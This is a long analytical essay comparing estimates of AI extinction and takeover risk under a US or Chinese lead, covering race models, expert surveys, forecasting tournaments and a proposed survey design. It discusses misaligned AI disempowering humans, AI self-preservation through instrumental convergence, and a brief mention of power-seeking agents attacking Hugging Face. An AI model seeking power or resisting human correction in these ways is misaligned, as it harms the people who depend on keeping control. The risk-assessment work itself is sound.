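Because *a* cannot be more than 1, racing cannot lower the risk if it adds more danger than the entire gap between the two countries' risks. For someone who thinks the countries are equally dangerous, as Barnett and Scher do, *d* is zero and extinction risk gives no reason to race. If racing adds different amounts to the two countries' risks, *r* is the average of those amounts, weighted by how likely each country would be to finish first without a race. *d* must include only the difference in risk caused by which country wins. If China's risk is higher partly because the races it wins are close, that part of the gap would remain if the United States won those races instead.

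The most important objection to the model is about *a*. A commenter who had built a similar model pointed out that niplav's version makes China certain to be first if the United States does not race. But China might slow down too, since each country speeds up partly because the other does, and the United States might go more slowly and still win. niplav accepted the point but did not know how to model it.

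The comparison depends heavily on how likely a more cautious United States is to finish first. Suppose it would still do so 20% of the time, and that its extinction risk would then be 5%, after the same five-point reduction that the model gives China. The overall risk without a race falls from 15% to 13%, below the 14.7% with one. Not racing also scores slightly higher on the post's own scale, at 0.758 against 0.755, even if an American victory without a race is worth no more than one after a race. Not racing has the lower extinction risk once the chance of still finishing first passes about 3.3%.

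The same commenter tentatively thought that China building alone would be safer than the United States winning a race. Even if China's risk only equaled the American 10%, not racing would be worth 0.765 in the original model, more than racing. In the commenter's own model, racing was harmful unless the inputs were badly distorted, but the commenter was not satisfied with that model and had not yet published it in full.

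The rule can also be applied to policies much milder than stepping aside. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety testing would add about 0.1% to the cost of training GPT-6, which was then likely to be $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI companies put the figure closer to 1% once staff, complexity and delay were included. Further rules requiring outside audits and checks on chip locations might add another 1%.

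If a 2% higher cost slowed American developers by 2%, they would lose about half a month of their six- or seven-month lead over two years. If that cut the chance of an American win from 82% to 80%, niplav's ten-point gap in extinction risk between the countries would imply 0.2 points of added risk (0.02 × 10). The rules would take effect only if America won, an 80% chance, so they would be worth having if they lowered the risk from American AI by more than 0.25 points (0.2 ÷ 0.8).

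### Other numbers that separate the countries

The estimate that a higher takeover risk accounts for about two fifths of the harm of a Chinese victory doesn't include a separate risk for each country, but niplav's model produces nearly the same split. In the model, a Chinese win in a race is worth 0.215 less than an American one. The higher risk accounts for 0.08 to 0.095 of that, or 37% to 44%, depending on whether the lost futures are given the Chinese or the American value. The two estimates may not be independent, and their agreement on the share doesn't show how large the extra risk is. Two fifths of the loss would correspond to about two points of extra risk if a Chinese win reduced the value of the future by 5%, and to about 20 points if it reduced it by half.

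Manifold's prediction market *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* estimates who would be responsible if extinction happened, rather than how likely extinction is if a given country leads. It has Anthropic at 55%, OpenAI at 48%, Google DeepMind at 35% and xAI at 28%. The companies it lists are all American, so a Chinese company would have to come under "another private company", at 28%, or perhaps under government laboratories, also at 28%.

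These are the chances that a company is responsible if extinction happens, not the chances of extinction if that company is first. Converting one into the other requires knowing how likely each country was to be first. Suppose an American developer is responsible for 80% of extinctions and a Chinese one for 20%. If the United States is first in 90% of futures, a Chinese lead is 2.25 times as dangerous as an American one, because China causes 20% of the extinctions with only 10% of the leads. If the United States is first in only 70%, an American lead is about 1.7 times as dangerous as a Chinese one.

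The market would be a poor source even for this calculation. It had nine traders using play money. Under its rules, the correct answer is the organization most responsible for the extinction, so the prices should add up to about 100%, but they add up to 365%.

### The odds of a joint project

The post tested the international project at only two chances of success. At 10%, trying for it was worth 0.748, slightly less than racing, and at 20% it was worth 0.774, slightly more. The two options are worth the same when the chance of success is 0.032 / 0.257, or about 12.5%. For extinction alone, the break-even point is less than 3%, because a failed attempt leaves a 15% risk, almost the same as a race, while success cuts the risk to 2%. With a 10% chance of success, the overall extinction risk is 13.7%, a percentage point below racing. If China is a year behind, give or take a year, the break-even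 points rise to 38% for overall value and 26% for extinction.

These thresholds exist only because a failed attempt at agreement leaves China to build alone. Another commenter, who advocates an international project, said that the United States should not stop by itself while it negotiates, since an adversary that expects no competition has less reason to sign. If the United States can race and negotiate at once, a 10% chance of agreement gives an extinction risk of 13.4% and a value of 0.777, both better than racing without negotiating. Any chance of agreement is then an improvement, provided that racing does not ruin the negotiations and negotiating does not slow the race.

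*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, recommends that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, which would delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. Five of the scenario's writers put the chance of something like this happening at between 3% and 15%, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026).

Nearly all of that range is below the model's 12.5%, and all of it is at or above the threshold for extinction alone. But the model uses the chance that an agreement succeeds if the United States tries for one, while the forecast also covers futures in which it never tries. If, for example, the chance of an agreement is 10% and the chance of a serious American attempt is 25%, an attempt would succeed 40% of the time, enough to make trying better than racing under either set of dates.

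Whether an attempt could succeed depends largely on inspection. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast interview about the plan, report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centers that countries could declare to each other. They also report that inspection equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center, and that a secret project running on smuggled chips could not keep up with open projects. If that is right, the difficulty of an agreement is mostly political. The forecast's figures suggest that the forecasters consider that difficulty very great.

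### Forecasts by policy instead of by country

The best-known forecasts of 2025 and 2026 give different risks for different policies, but not for a US lead and a Chinese lead. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, compared the main American options in a supplement to the scenario. The estimates, which Hamamoto reproduces, assume that the United States attempts each plan from early 2029. The table shows the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI, calculated as 100% minus Lifland's estimate of the chance of avoiding one.

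| American plan | Time from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over | Chance of misaligned takeover | Chance that the plan happens (range across five writers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| Sabotage China and use the longer lead for safety | About 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| Slow down through domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
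| Leading company uses some of its lead for safety | About 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
| Race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures, but is confident that the verified slowdown is substantially better than sabotage, a unilateral slowdown or a race. Takeover is also a broader outcome than extinction.

The 75% is the risk if the United States races, and should already include some futures in which China wins anyway. The 60% should also allow for the chance that China overtakes an American company that slows down. Neither figure is therefore an estimate for an American or a Chinese lead. The 15-point difference is an estimate of *r* − *ad*, the net effect of racing after taking account of China. Lifland thinks the extra danger from racing outweighs the better chance of an American win. niplav's model has the opposite result, but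 by a much smaller margin.

Lifland's figures imply a gap between the countries only if we also assume that their leaders would behave differently. If an American leader had a 50% chance of slowing down to use part of its lead for safety, a Chinese leader had a 20% chance, and each would otherwise race, then applying Lifland's risks for slowing down and for racing to both countries gives a risk of 67.5% under an American lead and 72% under a Chinese one, a gap of 4.5 points. To get niplav's ten-point gap, the American leader would have to be 67 percentage points more likely to slow down than the Chinese leader. The largest possible gap, if the American leader always slowed down and the Chinese leader never did, is 15 points.

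That calculation leaves out differences in skill and assumes a slowdown of only a few weeks. The two plans differ by about a tenth of a year, so most of Lifland's 15 points must come from how the leader uses its time and computing power. A leader that raised the chance of a verified agreement would have a larger effect. Moving from a race to an agreement cuts the takeover risk by 47 points, so if an American lead made an agreement ten points more likely than a Chinese lead, it would lower the risk by 4.7 points. Nobody has published an estimate of that difference, and it could as easily favor China if Beijing were readier to accept inspections.

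*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a similar set of estimates for five situations with decreasing political will and time for safety work. The estimated risk of an AI takeover is 7% in the best situation, where strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety, and 75% in the worst, where developers make almost no dedicated safety effort.

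Ryan Greenblatt also worked on *AI 2040*, so his estimates are not independent of Lifland's. For the best case, Greenblatt gives 7% and Lifland gives 28%, while niplav gives 2% for the joint project. The three plans differ in length and detail, but in all of them the leading countries slow down together. The estimates for these plans span 26 percentage points, compared with a gap of 10 points between niplav's estimates for an American and a Chinese victory.

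## How the estimates are elicited

The figures from niplav, Lifland and Greenblatt are each one person's judgment, and so are most of the odds that reach the public. Those odds became widely known in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios, but they were not all answers to the same question.

Surveys, forecasting tournaments and conditional questions are more systematic, but no survey, tournament or prediction market appears to have asked how likely extinction would be if the United States built transformative AI first, and how likely if China did. The closest market is about which organization would be responsible for an extinction. Kendiukhov describes creating it in *AI Doom Markets*, along with a market on how AI might kill everyone. In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, polled 350 foreign policy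 experts on a different question, how many actors would be able to build the strongest AI in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 46% expected a few and 54% expected dozens.

### Surveys of researchers

The best-known survey dates from 2023. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results. In one group of 1,321 respondents, the median probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures.

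AI Impacts randomly assigned other respondents slightly different versions of the question. In one version, the disaster came from humans' inability to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%. That is only one way for AI to cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Naming a mechanism probably made the disaster easier to imagine. A question about a Chinese lead that mentioned censorship or secrecy could raise the answers in the same way.

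Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of the questions assumed a doomer's point of view. He also doubted that most respondents had carefully analyzed the risk, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions did not say how AI would kill everyone.

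AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the 5% figure did not come from worried researchers being more likely to respond. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people to answer, and 15% of those invited responded. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate as everyone else. This is a good defense against the charge of bias, but it also means that many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the subject.

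O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking for probabilities at all, because they think such questions hide how uncertain and divided researchers are. In mid-2024 they asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and analysed 4,260 responses, from about 4% of the people they had invited. Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, while 10.6% named malicious use. These results are compatible with the 5% median, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about harms that are already happening.

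People who work on extinction risk give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 invitees to the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The organizers warned that such people had probably joined the field because they already thought the risk was serious. Critics added that most of the guests came from one part of the field.

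The attendees also interpreted the question in different ways. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans no longer existed in their present form.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an even higher estimate from a Harvard audience. Before the event began, the audience's median answer to nearly the same question as in the 2023 survey was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' figure. Part of the difference may come from two years of AI progress, or from the wording, since the Harvard version asked about unimpeded development. But the audience had chosen to attend an event on AI and extinction, so their views are unlikely to be typical.

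Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that their beliefs formed two clusters, one viewing AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they may not be able to control. The least worried experts knew the least about the arguments. Only 21% of all respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Anyone who sees AI as a tool will probably put extinction risk near zero whichever country leads. Surveying hundreds of such people could therefore reveal almost nothing about how the risk differs between a US lead and a Chinese lead.

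### Respondents in China

Few of these respondents work in China. Of those who told O'Donovan and colleagues where they worked, 8% (about 300 people) named China, and all of them had to answer in English. AI Impacts found that people whose first degree was from Asia were less likely than average to reply, but expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher median estimates of the risk. This group may not be typical of researchers in China, since "Asia" covers many countries and some of the group now work in the West.

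*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports 1,032 survey responses collected in China in 2021, partly through the social network WeChat. About 29% of the respondents were AI scholars or developers. Of all respondents, 68% said that strong AI, meaning AI at or above human level, would pose an existential risk. Yet 77% thought people should develop it, and 69% thought it could live in harmony with humans. Zeng and Sun asked only whether there was a risk, so someone who feared a 1% chance of extinction and someone who feared a 50% chance would both have said yes. Their 68% therefore can't be compared with the 5% from 2023.

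*Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024) polled 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. About 80% thought AI would do more good than harm, and the students ranked misaligned AI last among the possible causes of extinction. The online forum version reports that 60.7% thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. This suggests that many of them would care more about whether the two countries cooperated than about which one led, though students' views may differ from those of researchers.

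### Tournaments and panels

A tournament gives people more time to think and a reason to be accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their answers. Some were experts on AI or other dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions about politics and economics. Hadshar reports that the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

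After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from about 0.2% to 1% and the experts' median from 2% to 6%. When the institute instead asked them to assume that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year, the experts gave 3%. Changing the definition of advanced AI thus changed the experts' estimate by a factor of two, which is as large as niplav's gap between an American and a Chinese victory. The superforecasters' estimate also tripled when the institute moved the deadline from 2100 to 2200.

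Discussion barely changed people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes eight weeks of joint work in 2023 by 11 worried experts and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group's median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. But for a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group gave 40% and the skeptics 30%, so much of their disagreement was about timing. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the skeptics in 2450.

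The Forecasting Research Institute now runs LEAP, a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey wave from May and June 2026 in which experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median was 2% if AI progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid. These are the closest thing so far to estimates conditional on which country leads, because the same people judged the same outcome in two different worlds. The institute could ask the same question with a US lead and a Chinese lead in place of the two speeds. It also asked separately whether democracies would slide into authoritarianism, so panelists could express that worry without raising their catastrophe estimates.

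In an early wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict what other panelists would later say about AI progress, then reported the answers as if they were probabilities of the progress itself. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the report after readers pointed this out. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, without thinking there is a 25% chance that it will be.

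### Nobody left to score the forecast

Forecasters usually improve when somebody checks their predictions, but nobody could check a correct prediction of extinction. Forecasters would be scored only if humanity survived, and in that case a forecast of 0% would score best. A forecaster who wanted the best possible score should therefore say 0%, even if they believed the risk was 20%.

In late 2025, the combined forecast of 142 people on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 2% for the question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024). Many of them may have answered honestly, but the scoring gave them no reason to. In the online discussion *Are there superforecasts for existential risk?*, one participant decided to put less weight on the site's extinction forecasts after thinking about these incentives.

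The tournament used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and they were scored on how accurate those predictions were. The fifth of AI experts with the highest scores put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. If people who understand others' views are also better at forecasting, this is evidence that the risk is low.

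But that fifth was five people. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and that they are a small group who have often discussed forecasts together. The method rewards people for predicting what others think, even if the others are wrong. For a question about a US or Chinese lead, it would work best if Americans had to predict Chinese participants' answers and Chinese participants had to predict Americans', because neither group could then score well just by knowing how its own members think.

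### Conditional trees

Another approach is to find nearer events that would change people's estimates, because forecasts of those events can be scored. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would substantially change that estimate. Each event could branch into further events that would matter if it happened, which gives the method its name.

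The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions. One was whether, by 2050, developers would have to spend more than $5 million to disable or destroy an AI that had sought power, for example by hacking or taking control of financial accounts. The attack on Hugging Face partly fits this description, but whether it would count depends on what it cost to stop the agents. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much their estimate of extinction risk would change if it did or did not happen.

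From these answers, the researchers calculated each question's value of information, which is how much someone should expect to learn from the answer. A simplified version of the calculation starts from 17%, the experts' average estimate of extinction, and uses invented figures for one event. Suppose the event has a 20% chance of happening, and the risk of extinction is 45% if it happens and 10% if it does not. The average is still 17% (0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 10%). The estimate would rise by 28 points or fall by seven, so the average squared change is

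0.2 × 0.28² + 0.8 × 0.07² = 0.0196.

An oracle that revealed whether extinction would happen would move the estimate from 17% to either 100% or 0%, with an average squared change of 0.17 × 0.83, or 0.141. The question is therefore worth about 14% as much as the oracle. If the event had only a 1% chance and still raised the risk to 45%, the question would be worth about 0.6% as much, because its answer would almost certainly barely change the estimate.

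On the researchers' own scale, which also runs up to 100%, the best new question scored 6.34%. It asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. The best popular question from existing forecasting sites scored 0.28%. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative. But only eight people made these judgments, and they already thought the risk was low.

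The same calculation suggests that knowing which country leads would tell people little about whether extinction will happen. If the risk were 10% under one leader and 20% under the other, and each were equally likely to lead, learning the leader would provide about 2% as much information as the oracle. The leader could still matter a great deal for policy, since ten percentage points of extinction risk would be worth a large effort to avoid. Value of information measures how much a fact would reduce uncertainty, not how much good somebody could do by changing it.

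### Conditional pairs

Metaculus also lets people forecast the same outcome twice, once assuming that some other event happens and once assuming that it doesn't. In one such pair, 11 forecasters gave a US-China treaty on AI a 1% chance if the US banned TikTok or forced its sale, and a 5% chance if it did not.

The ban happened, so only the 1% forecast was scored. No treaty followed, and that question resolved as "No". Metaculus annulled the question about a treaty without a ban, so its 5% forecast will never be scored. A forecast of 50% would have left everyone's score the same. The interesting claim was that a ban made a treaty five times less likely, and nobody can check it against what happened because we can't observe what would have happened without the ban.

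One forecast in each such pair is annulled because its condition isn't met. Forecasters still have some reason to take both seriously beforehand, since either might count. But if they thought China had a 20% chance of building transformative AI first, their forecast for a Chinese lead would have only a 20% chance of counting. When the forecasts are about extinction, the remaining one can be scored only if people survive. With many pairs on similar subjects, someone could check whether forecasters' conditional estimates were right on average, but there will be only one first transformative AI.

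### How wording and loyalty distort a comparison

People's estimates of small probabilities depend heavily on how they are asked to express them. In the institute's surveys of the general public, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% in one version and one in 15 million in another, about 750,000 times smaller. The second version asked for odds instead of percentages and showed different examples of probabilities, and either change could explain the drop. Experts may be less easily swayed, but the tournament's background reading on AI listed earlier forecasts, which could have pulled their answers toward those numbers.

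Comparing a US lead with a Chinese lead adds a difficulty that general surveys do not have, because respondents may like one country more than the other. In the discussion *China won't win the AI race, but would it be much worse*, a commenter suspected that the preference for an American lead came partly from a feeling of "yay democracy, boo dictatorship". Dislike of the Chinese government can unintentionally raise a respondent's estimate of extinction under a Chinese lead, especially if the form gives them nowhere else to express it. Chinese respondents' dislike of American companies or the American military could likewise raise their estimates for a US lead.

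Surveying people from both countries makes it possible to estimate how much national loyalty biases their answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Americans on average think a Chinese lead would be 12 points riskier than an American one, while Chinese respondents think it would be four points safer. If loyalty biases both groups equally in opposite directions, it accounts for eight points in each group's answer, and the remaining difference is four points, with a Chinese lead riskier. The assumption of equal bias is strong, since the groups may also know different things. But in a survey of Americans alone, the whole 12 points would have looked like a difference in risk.

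### A question set

The following questions would avoid most of these problems. Every respondent would first read the same definitions.

- **Transformative AI** is AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025 better and more cheaply than people, and so would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.
- **The leader** is the country whose developers build it first, and **the lead** is the number of months until developers in the other country build it too.
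- **Extinction** means that fewer than 5,000 people are alive.
- **Disempowerment** means that more people than that survive, but humans can never again correct or shut down AI systems that act against them. Rule by a dictator with an obedient AI does not count.

The first definition is based on what AI can do rather than on economic growth, because growth might come years after a developer had built the system and possibly lost control of it.

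Respondents would then read a short scenario in four versions, with each country as leader and a lead of either six or 18 months:

> Developers in [the United States / China] build transformative AI in 2032. Developers in [China / the United States] are [6 / 18] months behind. The leader is ahead because of a discovery that researchers in either country could have made. The two countries have no agreement to slow down.

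Six months is close to the present gap, and 18 is the middle of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks the United States could achieve. Stating the lead keeps respondents from assuming that a Chinese victory means a closer race. The lucky discovery keeps them from inferring that China must have been reckless to get ahead, which brings the answers closer to causal estimates. Fixing the year matters because the LEAP experts gave very different risks for slow and rapid progress.

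For each version, respondents would divide 100% among four outcomes in the 30 years after transformative AI arrives:

1. Misaligned AI causes human extinction.
2. Humans survive, but misaligned AI disempowers them.
3. Humans keep control of AI, but one government or group uses it to hold power permanently.
4. None of these happens.

The third outcome lets people who fear an authoritarian future report that fear without raising their extinction estimate. To help explain their estimates, respondents would also judge how likely the leader is to spend at least half its lead on making its strongest system safer, and how likely its government is to find out in time that the system is dangerous.

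Half the respondents should see the American scenarios first and half the Chinese ones. In a separate group, each person should see only one country's scenarios, because people who see both may exaggerate the difference to make a point or shrink it to seem fair. Some respondents should answer in percentages and others in odds. If the gap between the countries appeared in only one format, it would probably be an effect of the format.

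The survey needs about equal numbers of respondents from the two countries, with a similar mix of alignment specialists and other AI researchers in each. Its Mandarin version needs to distinguish the two meanings of *anquan*, "safety" and "security". If individual estimates of the gap in risk between a US lead and a Chinese lead had a standard deviation of 15 points, 100 respondents per country would be enough to estimate each group's average gap to within about three points.

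Chinese respondents might be afraid to say that a Chinese lead is more dangerous, and some Americans might hesitate to say the opposite. An old survey technique can protect them on a yes-or-no question. Each person privately flips a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers honestly if it lands tails, so a yes doesn't reveal what that person believes. If 65% of people say yes to "Is a Chinese lead more dangerous?", about 50 points of that come from the coin. The other 15 points come from the half who answered honestly, so about 30% of people think so.

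Researchers should calculate the gap between each person's two estimates and then take the median of those gaps, because comparing the median estimates for the two scenarios can hide a difference that most respondents see. Suppose three respondents put the risk of extinction at 5%, 10% and 20% under an American lead and, in the same order, at 10%, 30% and 6% under a Chinese one. The median is 10% in both cases, though two of the three think a Chinese lead is more dangerous.

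### What the answers would support

Each main position implies a different pattern of estimates. The figures below are invented examples of the extinction risk a typical supporter of each position might give.

| Position | US leads by 6 months | US leads by 18 months | China leads by 6 months | China leads by 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A US lead is safer | 15% | 8% | 25% | 20% |
| A Chinese lead is as safe or safer | 15% | 12% | 14% | 8% |
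| The race matters more than the leader | 25% | 8% | 25% | 8% |
| Alignment is too hard for anyone | 85% | 84% | 85% | 84% |

In the first row, the extra year helps an American leader more than a Chinese one, which would happen if only the American leader were likely to use it for safety. The second row has the opposite pattern, because a party confident of its lead would have time to stop an AI that threatened it. If the answers looked like the third row, the leader's nationality would have no effect of its own. People could still favor an American lead if they thought the United States could lead by 18 months and China by at most six, because they would then be comparing a risk of 8% with one of 25%.

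The question about using the lead for safety would help explain a gap between the extinction risks given for a US lead and a Chinese lead. If respondents who thought the two countries equally likely to slow down also gave them equal risks, most of the disagreement would be about whether each country would slow down. If those respondents still gave different risks, they would have to be thinking of something else, such as skill at alignment or warnings that fail to reach a country's leaders. If the gap were large for permanent rule by one government but small for extinction, respondents' main objection to the other country would be political.

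These answers would still be opinions that nobody could score, so researchers could add questions about events that will be settled soon, as in the conditional trees. For example, they could ask whether Chinese regulators will, by the end of 2028, publicly halt an AI company's training over loss of control, and whether an American company will delay its strongest model by at least three months for safety. Respondents would forecast both events and say how each would change the gap between their estimates for the two countries. By 2029, researchers would know which respondents had better predicted how each country behaves, and whether those respondents had changed their estimates as they had said they would.
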